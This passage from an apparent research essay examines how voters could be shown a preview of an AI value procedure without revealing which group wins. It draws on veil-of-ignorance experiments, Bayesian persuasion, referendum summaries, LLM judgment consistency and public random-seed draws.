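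The gap between 66% and 30% probably exaggerates how much the veil makes people stick to a choice. The informed participants in this comparison had started with bad fields, so many may have chosen to help the worst-off out of self-interest and would stop once it no longer benefited them. The second choice was also hypothetical, and the harvest bonus was never more than £1.50. Even so, about a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil changed their minds. A bloc that discovered it had voted away its way of life would have a much stronger reason to regret its choice.

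### Hiding income does not hide moral beliefs

People who don't know how rich they will be still know what they believe. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people’s fairness judgments*, shows why this can divide them. In his model, a person's best action is a weighted average of three points: what pays most, what others do, and what the person thinks is right. Let the weights be *c*, *n* and *m*. If two people have moral ideals *x* and *y* but are otherwise alike, their actions will differ by

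*m* / (*c* + *n* + *m*) × |*x* − *y*|

Suppose their ideals are 10 points apart and the weights are 3, 1 and 1. Their actions then differ by 2 points. If something makes them think harder about morality and raises *m* from 1 to 4, both become less selfish, but their actions then differ by 5 points.

Kurschilgen's experiment used 36 choices in which one player could give up money to raise or lower another player's income. Some participants had to state what they thought was morally right before they knew which of the two roles they would have. This made them 92% more willing to give up money in their later, real choices, and made those choices 33% more polarized. When asked what was right, 47% of the deciding players favoured the largest total, 18% favoured the worse-off player, 18% favoured equality, and 14% thought it right to be selfish. Telling participants what most earlier players had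 done did not significantly reduce the polarization.

In this experiment, people disagreed about how to divide money. A value procedure would also have to deal with religion, the treatment of animals and how children should grow up. For many voters, the most important question is whose moral outlook the AI will act on, and a preview that hid everyone's future income could still reveal the answer. Voters might then think less about their own wealth and more about whether their beliefs win, which would make the vote less selfish but worsen the conflict between blocs. Political orientation made little difference in the tree-harvesting studies, but this is only mildly encouraging because few people have political convictions about how to harvest trees in a game.

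The experiments are therefore most relevant to the parts of a preview that deal with income, health or safety. They suggest that many people who do not know their own share will give weight to those who end up worst off. None of the experiments asked people to choose between a known fallback and a procedure that might be flawed, so they provide little evidence on whether a format helps voters detect a flawed procedure.

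### Testing formats on simulated voters

Experiments with real electorates would be slow and expensive, so it is tempting to test disclosure formats on AI agents playing voters. Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's income experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents ran on large language models, and each had a persona, a written description of the person it was to play. In further runs, they varied the origin of the model and the language of the persona. They compared the AI groups with 34 of the original human groups.

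| Groups | Highest average with a minimum | Highest minimum | Another rule | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| AI, main experiment (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| AI, Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| AI, US models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| AI, English personas (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI, Mandarin personas (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| AI, Spanish personas (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

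In the main experiment, 88% of the AI groups chose the highest average with a minimum, compared with 68% of the human groups. Part of this difference arose because seven human groups in Warsaw had to stop after five minutes without agreeing, while all the other human groups agreed. Among groups that agreed, the shares were 97% for AI and 85% for humans, a gap that could easily be chance with so few groups. Deck and colleagues also found that individual agents moved closer to their group's decision than individual students did.

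The differences among the AI groups are harder to dismiss. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, a rule that only one of the 81 human groups had chosen. With Spanish personas, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four when the personas were in English. If changing the model or the language can change the result this much, a designer who tested two formats on a single model could not tell whether the one that did better would also do better with human voters. A designer could also keep changing the set-up until it produced the answer they wanted.

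Agents that agree too readily would make a format look better at preventing conflict than it is. The agents also have nothing to lose, since their payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues used language models to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, which are overall differences between conditions, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect is larger for some people than for others. There would be an interaction of this kind if a format changed the votes of foreseen losers more than those of foreseen winners.

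Simulated voters could still help find confusing wording, or hints that reveal which bloc wins, because people can check each reported problem. To compare formats, designers would need to repeat the test with several models and languages, then check whether any difference that persisted also appeared among people with something at stake.

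## Can a summary inform voters without telling them who wins?

A summary is much shorter than the forecast it replaces, so its value depends on what its writer keeps. The table lists six types of summary, roughly from coarse to fine, and applies them to the three-bloc example. There, rejecting the procedure leaves each bloc with 50, a sound procedure gives one bloc 100 and the other two 30 each, and a flawed one leaves every bloc with 10. The table's entries and the later calculations about these blocs are invented.

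| Summary | If the procedure is sound | If it is flawed | Can a bloc tell whether it wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit verdict | Pass | Fail | Not if the judge is impartial |
| Grade | B | E | Not if the grader is impartial |
| Welfare statistics | Average 53.3, highest 100, lowest 30 | Average, highest and lowest all 10 | No |
| Results by rank | 100, 30, 30 | 10, 10, 10 | Not if the blocs are alike |
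| Description of content | "Religion has little place in public life" | "Nobody may leave their district" | Often |
| Random biographies | A comfortable life in a secular city | A life of confinement | Usually |

### From one bit to a life story

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would return a one-bit verdict, but even that can change voters' beliefs about who wins if they know something about the judge. Suppose the judge belongs to bloc A, and voters think there is a one-in-three chance that he passes sound procedures only when A wins. A pass then lowers each of the other two blocs' estimated chances of winning from 33% to 29%, the lowest at which they would still vote yes. If those blocs suspected him any more strongly, they would reject a procedure that all three blocs had wanted.

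Voters also need to know what a pass means, and it has to mean that the average across blocs is better than the fallback. If it meant only that the procedure works as designed, voters couldn't tell whether the procedure does more good than harm. If it meant that most blocs gain, the judge would pass an outcome of 60, 60 and 20 and fail one of 100, 30 and 30, although only the second has a better average than the fallback.

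Even then, a one-bit summary applies the same standard of caution to every voter. Risk-neutral voters want the procedure that gives 100, 30 and 30, while more cautious voters would rather keep their 50. A grade with several levels lets each voter set their own threshold. Welfare statistics do this better, because a voter who cares about the average can check it and a maximin voter can check the lowest figure.

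The average, highest and lowest figures determine the whole distribution when there are only three blocs, but not when there are five. Outcomes of 100, 50, 50, 50, 0 and of 100, 100, 50, 0, 0 have the same average, highest and lowest figures, but twice as many blocs are ruined in the second. A report that listed the outcomes by rank would show this difference without naming any bloc.

All these figures depend on a definition of well-being, which a value procedure may get wrong. For example, an AI that believed smiley faces were happy could fill the solar system with them and report record average well-being. Voters who saw only the statistics would approve, but one sentence about what the solar system contained would be enough to warn them.

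Another weakness of a report by rank is that it passes the position test only if voters cannot tell the blocs apart in some other way. If one bloc makes up 60% of the population and the report gives the size of each group, everyone can see how that bloc does. Voters may also learn from each other. *The Perverse Politics of Polarization* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2023) studies votes in which people do not know who will gain but suspect that others might know. Voters become wary of a policy *because* other people support it. This can lead a majority to vote against its own preferences, even when voters think it unlikely that anyone is better informed. A report of "100, 30, 30" could encourage this suspicion, since every bloc learns from it that most blocs lose. If bloc A then campaigned hard for a yes vote, B and C might wonder whether A knew it would gain.

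Voters can detect the smiley faces from a description of content, but such descriptions often reveal who wins and who loses. If voters read that religion has little place in public life, the religious bloc knows it has lost. The other two blocs now each have an even chance of getting 100, so they expect 65 and vote yes. The procedure passes, but the religious bloc has not agreed to a fair gamble. A safer description would keep to Rawls's primary goods, for example by reporting whether anyone goes hungry or whether people can leave a job, a marriage or a country.

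Biographies show how the parts of a life fit together, which no statistic can do. But they are the hardest summaries to strip of position, because little of a life story remains without religion, family, work or language. Suppose voters know that the procedure is sound and read about one randomly chosen person whose bloc they can recognise. The result of the referendum would then depend on whom the oracle drew. One time in three, the person belongs to the winning bloc, and the other two blocs vote the procedure down. Otherwise, the person belongs to a losing bloc, and the other two blocs vote yes.

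Small sets of biographies can also miss rare harms. If 1% of people lead terrible lives, 20 random biographies have only an 18% chance of including one of them, and voters would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Reporting the lowest level of well-being would reveal the problem in one number, but only if the AI measured well-being correctly.

### Why a finer summary can be worse for a group

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) defined when one source of information is better than another. He calls one experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, it lets the decision-maker achieve anything the second would. This is true whenever someone could produce the second experiment's result from the first's alone, adding random noise if necessary. Blackwell proved the converse for cases with two possible states of the world, and the general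 theorem is now named after him.

By this standard, a full preview is more informative than a report by rank, because anyone with the preview could write the report. Anyone with the report could then calculate the average, and anyone with the average could work out a grade based on it. Biographies do not fit this order, because nobody could work out the lowest level of well-being from ten life stories, or write the stories from that figure. Neither of these two summaries is therefore better for every decision.

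For someone who decides alone and maximises expected utility, a more informative summary can't have negative value, because she can ignore whatever doesn't improve her decision (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025). But a voter who ignores information can't make the other voters ignore it too.

In the three-bloc example, a full preview is worth nothing to blocs that vote together, because two of them always block the procedure. A bloc that could decide alone would accept only when it was going to win. It would then expect 65 instead of 50, so the preview would be worth 15 to it. News about only the flaws is worth 3 in either case, because it never divides the blocs.

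Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) generalize this in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*. They compare what a voter would pay for information if she were deciding alone with what she would pay for her group to have it. She would pay more for the group to have it if the group would otherwise choose something she dislikes, and less if the information would lead the group to choose something she dislikes.

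Figueroa and colleagues tested this on 159 students in Colombia. Each student joined two computer players in choosing between a status quo and a change by majority vote. Before the vote, the student alone decided whether to pay for a signal that would show everyone how good the change was. In the first round, the computer players had the same payoffs as the student, which revealed how much the signal was worth to that student personally. In later rounds, the researchers changed the computer players' payoffs and offered the signal again at that price.

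When the signal could change a student's own preferred option, disagreement with partners before the signal made the student 42 percentage points more likely to buy it, while the prospect of disagreement after it made the student 16 to 20 points less likely. When the signal could not change the student's preference, neither kind of disagreement had a clear effect. The partners were computers, so the experiment doesn't capture concern for other people, but it suggests that voters can distinguish information that unites a group from information that splits it. Blocs that begin in agreement might therefore choose a quality summary over a full preview if asked. Blocs that already distrust each other could be more eager for all kinds of information.

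Full information can also harm voters outside the three-bloc example. Gersbach (2000), in *Public information and social choice*, proves that for any collective choice rule that meets a few mild conditions, there are payoffs under which public information leaves an arbitrary subset of voters, possibly a majority, worse off. In the earlier case of 60, 60 and 20, a full preview lowers even the expected payoff of every bloc. *Should Politicians be Informed?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about politicians who promise public goods to part of the electorate. If the budget is large enough, voters do better when neither they nor the politicians know who will benefit.

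By contrast, *Allocation of Information by Majority Decisions* (Gersbach, 1992) finds that a majority always prefers public disclosure before a vote on a project. In that model, the median voter on the project is also the median voter on whether to get the information. The three blocs have no such fixed median voter, because they are all in the same position until the preview determines which of them ends up in the majority. A value procedure resembles the three-bloc case if nobody can guess who will win, but it may be closer to Gersbach's project if everybody can roughly foresee its effects, and hiding positions would then achieve less.

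### Who draws the categories?

Whoever decides what counts as a pass may want the procedure to be approved. Economists study this problem as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender cannot lie about the result of an investigation but can choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible but must by law report everything his investigation finds.

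Suppose a designer wants voters to approve value procedures. Of every 100 procedures, 30 are sound, and voters approve a procedure if they are at least 50% confident that it is sound. If they are told nothing, they reject all 100. If they are told the truth about each one, they approve the 30 sound ones. The designer can get more approved with a test that recommends all 30 sound procedures and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of the recommended procedures are then sound, so voters approve all 60, even though they know how the test works and why the designer chose it.

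Voters gain nothing from this test, even though it never fails a sound procedure. Half the procedures they approve are sound, which is just enough to make approving as good as rejecting. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's general model, too, the sender's best design typically leaves the receiver indifferent between two choices.

Voters are harder to exploit when they require more confidence before approving a procedure. If an unsound procedure did nine times as much harm as a sound one did good, they would approve a procedure only if they were at least 90% confident it was sound. The designer could then get only about 3 unsound procedures approved along with the 30 sound ones, and the share of procedures approved would fall from 60% to 33%. The confidence threshold matters most when voters underestimate how bad a failure could be.

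Finer grades give the designer other ways to mislead. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a school that turns scores from 0 to 100 into grades. One employer hires students whose expected score is at least 80, and a less desirable employer hires those whose expected score is at least 40. All scores are equally likely, and the school values a place at the better employer at 1 and a place at the other at 0.9. The school's best scheme gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. A students then average exactly 80, and B students exactly 40. In a vote on value procedures, the equivalent would be to give the worst disasters the top grade, where the good results would keep the average respectable.

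A rule that every grade must cover one unbroken range would stop this. But Chen and colleagues prove that such a rule always leaves the designer with at least half of the best payoff available without it, and at least two-thirds when all scores are equally likely. In the school example, the rule barely lowers the school's payoff, from 0.925 under the strange scheme to 0.92 under a plain cut at 80. The rule also wouldn't stop the designer who passes 60 procedures out of 100, because that designer could rank them by quality and set the pass mark just below the sixtieth. Someone other than the designer therefore has to set the pass mark, preferably before anyone has run the procedure.

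### Persuading one majority at a time

A designer can also exploit differences between voters. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters and a proposal that will give one of them 1.1 and take 1 from each of the others. If the voters don't know who will win, they reject the proposal because each expects a loss on average. If they are told who will win, they still reject it because two of them will lose. But a politician can get it approved every time by truthfully naming one loser. The other two then have an even chance of winning, so each expects a small gain and votes yes.

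With three blocs, this is a sound procedure that gives one bloc 90 and the others 20. The average is 43.3, well below the fallback. Suppose the blocs are religious voters, livestock farmers and city-dwellers. The designer prepares one line for each bloc that might lose, about the decline of religion, the end of livestock farming or the emptying of the cities. Two blocs always lose, so the designer tosses a coin to decide which loser's line to publish. The other two blocs then have an even chance of winning, so each expects 55 and approves. Every published line is true, but all three blocs are worse off in expectation than if they had read nothing. One random biography would cause the same mistake two times in three, even if no designer were trying to mislead.

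Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that, under simple majority rule, a single persuader who wants approval always leaves a majority no better off than if voters had received no information, and sometimes leaves it worse off. This can happen even if all the voters would agree once they knew the truth, because partial information can make them disagree.

Their main remedy is a higher voting threshold. If everyone must agree, persuasion cannot make anyone worse off on average, since each voter has a veto. A majority that would reject the proposal without information therefore does at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority. But voters may reject good proposals too. Whether the three blocs would do so depends on the summary. The religious bloc would veto a procedure whose summary described the decline of religion, but all three blocs would accept one described as "100, 30,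 30", because none of them would know that it loses. No country could require unanimity from millions of voters, but a supermajority large enough to need votes from every major bloc would offer some of the same protection.

The designer has even more power if voters receive different summaries. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and three equally likely states of the world. Each state suits a different pair of voters, and the seventh voter always wants the candidate. No public message can produce the four votes needed, but private messages can every time. The sender recommends the candidate to the three voters who gain and to one of the four who lose, chosen at random. Anyone who gets the recommendation thinks she is twice as likely to gain as to lose, which is just enough to persuade her.

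Private messages are also easier to plan than public ones. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) shows that a computer can find the best set of private messages efficiently, while finding even a roughly optimal public message is intractable in general. An AI assistant that tailored its explanation of the preview to each voter would be a private channel of this kind. It might be helpful, but it would give up the protection that comes from everyone reading the same text.

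The obvious alternative is to have one team argue for the procedure and another argue against it. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) find that senders with directly opposed interests usually end up revealing everything. That is too much for a partial-disclosure format, because the team arguing against a sound procedure could tell two blocs that they will lose. Organisers could limit both teams to questions about quality, but this result about full disclosure depends on the senders having a wide choice of investigations. When they have very few, competition can even reduce what voters learn. The teams would need freedom to test anything about how well the procedure works, but no access to information about who gains from it.

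### Short summaries in real referendums

Voters in referendums already rely on short summaries of measures that few of them read in full. The evidence on these summaries comes from ordinary laws, so it shows whether a page of text can change votes but provides little information about AI forecasts.

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, ordinary voters write the summary. A panel of about two dozen, chosen to be representative, studies one ballot measure for five days and writes a Citizens' Statement for the rest of the electorate. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, examined a statement from the first year. In an online experiment, reading it changed what voters knew about the issue, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey also linked use of the statement to voting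 choices, but its results were more mixed, and a survey cannot show that the statement caused the difference.

Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues explain that Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review exists because voters often lack essential information about a measure and do not trust experts or politicians to supply it. Oregon made the review permanent after a 2010 trial and convened two panels of 24 in 2012. Wubbold concludes in *Evaluating the Impact of Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review (CIR) on Voter* that voters find the review's recommendations useful and informative.

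A similar panel could write the summary of a preview, and it would have less reason than the designer to set a low pass mark. But its members would each belong to a bloc, and they would have to see more than they told everyone else. They would be in the position of the judge from bloc A, with 24 chances for a leak. It may be safer for the panel to choose the statistics, the pass mark and the questions about content before the preview exists, and leave the answers to be filled in later.

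Summaries by campaigners can change votes too. In 2008, an advocacy campaign in Oregon distributed ballot guides in a randomised field experiment with more than 300,000 registered voters. The guides changed how people voted on initiatives without changing how many voted, and they appear to have caused the defeat of at least one initiative. Wording also mattered in the tree-harvesting studies, where the veil had a significant effect only when the experimenters described the principles in words. A neutral panel's page would have to compete with many others that nobody had checked for quality or position.

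### What people saw when companies asked about AI rules

Public exercises on the behaviour of AI systems have asked people to judge either principles or model answers. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements of principle for a chatbot and let them add their own. In its 2025 collective alignment work, OpenAI had people from several countries rank a model's answers to contentious questions, then compared the rankings with its own written rules. Neither exercise was a ratification, because the companies decided what to do with the results. Participants also saw no forecast of what society would be like if an AI followed their choices.

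The difference between principles and answers resembles the difference in law between general rules and decided cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who work from both. A rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases and settle its ambiguities. Someone who votes on a principle alone has to guess how the AI will interpret it.

A principle is a coarse summary of behaviour. Believers and atheists might both approve of "The AI should respect everyone's beliefs", each expecting the AI to favour their own view of what respect requires. If they read the AI's answer to a question about prayer in schools, they would learn much more about how it applies the principle, but one side might discover that it had lost. Answers about medical emergencies or fraud would test the AI's judgement with less risk of dividing believers from atheists,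 but would not show voters what it does when people disagree about religion.

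## What do outcomes across many random seeds tell voters?

Each summary described so far condenses a single forecast. But a value procedure may well use chance, so it could give a different result each time it runs. Its designers could then run it many times with different random seeds and publish the whole range of outcomes. Voters would see what kinds of future the procedure leads to, but nobody would know which one they would get.

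### Why one procedure can give different results

Today's language models write roughly one word at a time. The model gives every possible next word a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. A different word early in an argument can lead to a different conclusion. Chance also affects training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that the random seed can affect the order in which the model meets its training examples and the starting values of the numbers that training adjusts. A value procedure that modelled people's moral growth would add more chance events, such as who happens to persuade whom. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". For example, a person has spread if there is a 30% chance that they will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can predict.

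Nobody has measured how much the outcomes of a real value procedure vary across random seeds. Experiments on the moral and political judgments of language models give a rough idea of how much chance matters in current systems. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, twice a day for 30 days. From one run to the other on the same day, an action's score switched between positive and negative in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models, three times each. In each set-up, the yes-or-no verdict varied on at most seven scenarios. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026),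 one model gave the same answer to an identical prompt only 85.6% of the time, while two others did so 97.5% and 98.8% of the time.

How a question is asked can affect a model's answer much more than chance does. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models, all now fairly old, who was to blame in 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum. They then changed the text or the instructions while keeping the underlying conflict the same.

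| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs did not all agree) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| The narrator's point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict, not after | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

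GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model when nothing changed, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions appeared in a different place. (The last two rows come from only 100 dilemmas.) Newer models seem to cope better with rewording. Each of Madur's five models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, and *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that paraphrasing seldom changed a model's stance. However, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models answered political multiple-choice questions very consistently over five runs but shifted their answers towards whatever political preferences the prompt expressed. Some apparent changes of view are artefacts of the test, since *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse a multiple-choice question or fail to address the central claim.

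Even a little randomness could affect a long procedure. If a procedure made 100 separate judgments, each with a 1% chance of coming out differently on another run, there would be a 63% chance that at least one changed. The changes would tend to fall on contested questions, which are the ones people would most want the procedure to settle. Across Vasilyev's chatbots and days, 94% of scores were within one point of the median for the action being scored, on a scale from −5 to +5. But the expansion of parole and asylum admissions got a positive score in 54% of responses, a negative one in 29% and zero in the rest.

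Chance in training may matter less as models improve. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the seed used in its final training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained on different seeds became similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. If this trend continues, a very capable AI might reach nearly the same result on every seed, and publishing the range of outcomes would then amount to publishing a full preview.

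### Vote first, draw the seed afterwards

No one has tried this format, but it would need at least four steps:

1. The designers freeze the program, including its instructions and the order in which it considers questions.
2. They forecast its results on many randomly chosen seeds and publish every outcome, including which bloc wins each time.
3. The public votes on the procedure.
4. If the vote passes, officials draw the binding seed in public and the AI acts on the result.

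The order of these steps matters. If people knew the seed before the vote, anyone able to run the program could find out who would win. If the designers could edit the program after the draw, they could change the result. Small edits might be enough, since Vasilyev found that scores shifted when the same items appeared in a different order. Three of the chatbot services also changed during the month with little or no sign in the interface, so a "frozen" program would have to be a copy that outsiders can check.

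Yudkowsky proposed the draw in 2004, though only half seriously and without a vote. He remarks that some random seed might make you the ruler of Australia, but nobody knows which, so there isn't much point in fighting over it. He would roll thirteen six-sided dice to choose the seed, then auction the dice on eBay. The seed length he gives as an example allows about 4.3 billion seeds, and thirteen is the smallest number of dice that can cover them all. He adds that if people could agree on a particular seed they wanted, CEV could take that into account later.

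A designer who chooses a seed after seeing its result, instead of rolling for it, could favor one bloc. Yudkowsky uses "gerrymandering" to mean searching through acceptable solutions for one that suits you especially well. He would allow programmers about three tries if a whole design fails, but regards sixteen as far too many. For seeds, suppose each of three blocs wins on a third of them. A designer who secretly tried three seeds and kept the best one for bloc A would raise A's chance of winning from 33% to 70%, and sixteen tries would raise it to 99.8%.

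If a public draw is held after the vote, no official knows during the vote who will win. This weakens the complaint that losers could make if officials hid a forecast from them, and voters need not suspect that others have inside information. A designer who must publish every run also cannot sway the result by revealing only one loser.

### How much of the veil remains?

In the three-bloc example (100 for the winner, 30 for each loser, and a fallback of 50), the effect of publishing everything depends on how often each bloc wins. The table assumes that the procedure is sound on every seed and that voters care only about their expected payoff.

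| Share of seeds won by A, B and C | What A, B and C expect | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 53.3, 53.3, 53.3 | Passes, all in favour |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 72, 51, 37 | Passes, C against |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 72, 44, 44 | Fails, B and C against |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100, 30, 30 | Fails, B and C against |

When every bloc has an equal chance of winning, voters can see every possible future in full and still have no reason to divide. In the bottom row, the seed makes no difference to who wins, so the vote goes as it would under a full preview. The format therefore keeps voters behind the veil only to the extent that chance decides who wins. The middle rows have the same average, 53.3, but different voting results. Bloc B needs at least two chances in seven to vote yes, so it votes yes when the chances are 60%, 30% and 10% but no when they are 60%, 20% and 20%.

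If chance doesn't decide enough, designers could add more. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that if a preview would lift a veil of ignorance, deliberate randomness might replace part of the veil, but she did not work out how. The procedure could decide the winner some of the time and an equal lottery the rest of the time. When the procedure alone gives chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the lottery would have to decide about 80% of the time before bloc C would vote yes. This is a serious drawback, since the AI would then mostly ignore whatever it had worked out about people's values. In the example, the lottery doesn't lower the average benefit, because the total is the same whoever wins. It would lower it considerably if the procedure tended to pick the winner whose victory was best for everyone.

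### What clean runs do and do not rule out

The range of outcomes also contains quality information, because it shows how often the procedure goes wrong by bad luck. Suppose it leads to disaster on 1% of seeds. The chance of seeing no disaster in 299 random runs would be 0.99 to the power 299, which is just under 5%. After 299 clean runs, voters could therefore put the rate of disaster below 1% with 95% confidence. In the three-bloc example with equal chances, voters would accept any rate below about 7.7%, so 38 clean runs would do. If a disaster meant extinction, 1% would be far too high, and getting below one in a million would take about three million runs. (Deliberately searching the seeds for the worst outcome is a separate format.)

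Drawing the binding seed from the published list would still leave some uncertainty, because a seed fixes the chance events inside a program but not those in the world. Yudkowsky points out that even a bird chirping at the programmers' window could affect the distant future.

The bound covers only luck that differs between runs, not an error common to all of them. If the AI mistakes smiley faces for happy people and its forecast counts them the same way, every run will look wonderful. Suppose voters initially give this kind of hidden flaw a 10% chance. Clean runs are just as likely with the flaw as without it, so the chance is still 10% after 299 of them, or three million. In the three-bloc example, that is enough to make voters reject the procedure. If the forecast can detect a common flaw, one run will reveal it, and the other 298 add no further evidence about it.

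Reruns can also make an incoherent procedure look reliable. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked models to reason within a single school of ethics and checked whether their answers to different scenarios contradicted each other. The rate of contradiction reached 78%. A model could give the same contradictory answers on every seed. Each of the five models Madur tested was nearly always consistent across its own runs, but on 21 of the 100 scenarios at least one model usually gave a different verdict from the others. To find such errors, testers would have to vary the model and the instructions as well as the seed.

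### Simulated maps in court

American courts have some experience with this wider kind of test from disputes over gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one group. Experts use a computer to draw thousands of maps that follow a state's stated rules, then check whether the official map is unusual among them. The mathematician Moon Duchin calls this the "ensemble method" or "extreme outlier approach".

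Justice Elena Kagan relied on such evidence in her dissent from the Supreme Court's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). She observed that mapmakers can now generate thousands of maps and keep the one that most favors their party, but that the same technology can also expose such maps. North Carolina's map was more extreme than all 3,000 simulated maps. Kagan argued that judges could make this comparison without inventing their own idea of fairness, because the baseline came from the state's own criteria, excluding partisan gain. The majority still held that federal courts could not decide such claims.

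Independent teams could check a value procedure in a similar way, by running it under many reasonable wordings, models and question orders and recording how often each bloc won. If bloc A won on 60% of seeds under the designers' wording but on about a third under nearly every other wording, voters would have good reason to suspect the designers. Voters would not see this gap if the teams only reran the designers' version on new seeds.

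A comparison with many generated outcomes is only as fair as the rules used to generate them. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama wanted to judge its map by the average number of majority-minority districts across millions of maps drawn without regard to race. The Supreme Court refused, partly because the Voting Rights Act requires judges to consider all the circumstances and not a single benchmark. The Court took a different approach in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), holding that minority voters are entitled to whatever chance the state's permissible criteria give them, "nothing less and nothing more". It added that if those criteria yield many maps with majority-minority districts, and a state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, this strongly suggests a racial motive.

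Bloc C, which wins on only 10% of seeds, would face the same question. By the reasoning in *Callais*, it has no complaint if the procedure's rules are acceptable and nobody has tampered with them. But C might reply that it is being asked to vote on those very rules. An ensemble can show that a result is unusual under a given set of rules, but people have to judge the rules some other way.

### Can people read a range of outcomes?

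A list of 299 futures is of little use if voters misread it. Researchers have tested two kinds of chart that may help. One of them, the quantile dotplot, shows a distribution as a fixed number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot, so people can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes, Matthew Kay and colleagues, participants used different displays to decide when to catch a bus and earned more money for better decisions. With 50-dot plots, their decisions were worth on average 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a display that left out the uncertainty.

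A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome. Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar found in 2015 that people judged two or three uncertain quantities together much more accurately with these animations than with standard charts. For most questions about a single quantity, the animations made little difference.

Voters would need to see how the blocs' results go together. If one of the three blocs wins on each seed, with equal chances, a separate dotplot for each bloc would put a third of its dots at 100 and two-thirds at 30. The plots would look the same if all three blocs won together on a third of seeds and lost together on the rest, though the blocs would then have no conflict over the outcome. An animation would show the difference within a few frames. But someone who watched only 20 frames would probably miss a disaster that happens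 on 1% of seeds, while a plot of 100 dots could show it as one dot far from the others. A ballot guide could include both.

It is unclear how well these results would carry over to a ratifying vote. Catching a bus is a familiar, low-stakes decision, and waiting time has an obvious scale. People vote on a value procedure once, and they disagree about how to score a future. A believer who watches one frame in which her religion has died out may also give that frame far more weight than its share of the seeds justifies.

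### Is it fair to draw lots for the future?

Many people would find it absurd to choose at random whose values an AI acts on. If one outcome is morally better than another, the AI should choose it, and if the AI can't tell which is better, picking one at random seems reckless.

The best reply is that lotteries are fair between equal claims. The philosopher John Broome argues that when several people have equal claims to something they cannot share, giving each an equal chance partly satisfies every claim, while giving it to one of them does nothing for the others. Harsanyi's average does not reflect this difference, since in the three-bloc example it is 53.3 whether the designers name bloc A the winner or draw lots. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theory on these grounds in 1967. The blocs can also check for themselves that a draw is fair, without first agreeing on whose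 values are right.

This defence works only if each bloc's chance of winning matches the strength of its claim. Three blocs of equal size have a good case for a one-third chance each. If their chances are instead 60%, 30% and 10%, those numbers are a by-product of how the program works, and calling the result a lottery does not make it fair. If the blocs differ in size, there is also a case for giving larger ones a better chance, which the public would have to settle before the draw.

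The defence also doesn't apply to questions that have a right answer. Arbital's two physicists would not roll dice to settle the mass of the electron. Someone who thinks it is a fact that farming animals is wrong will likewise object to a random draw that might permit it. If half the seeds produce a verdict against livestock farming and the other half a verdict allowing it, that person will conclude that the procedure has failed to find the right answer, rather than that it has found two equally good ones.

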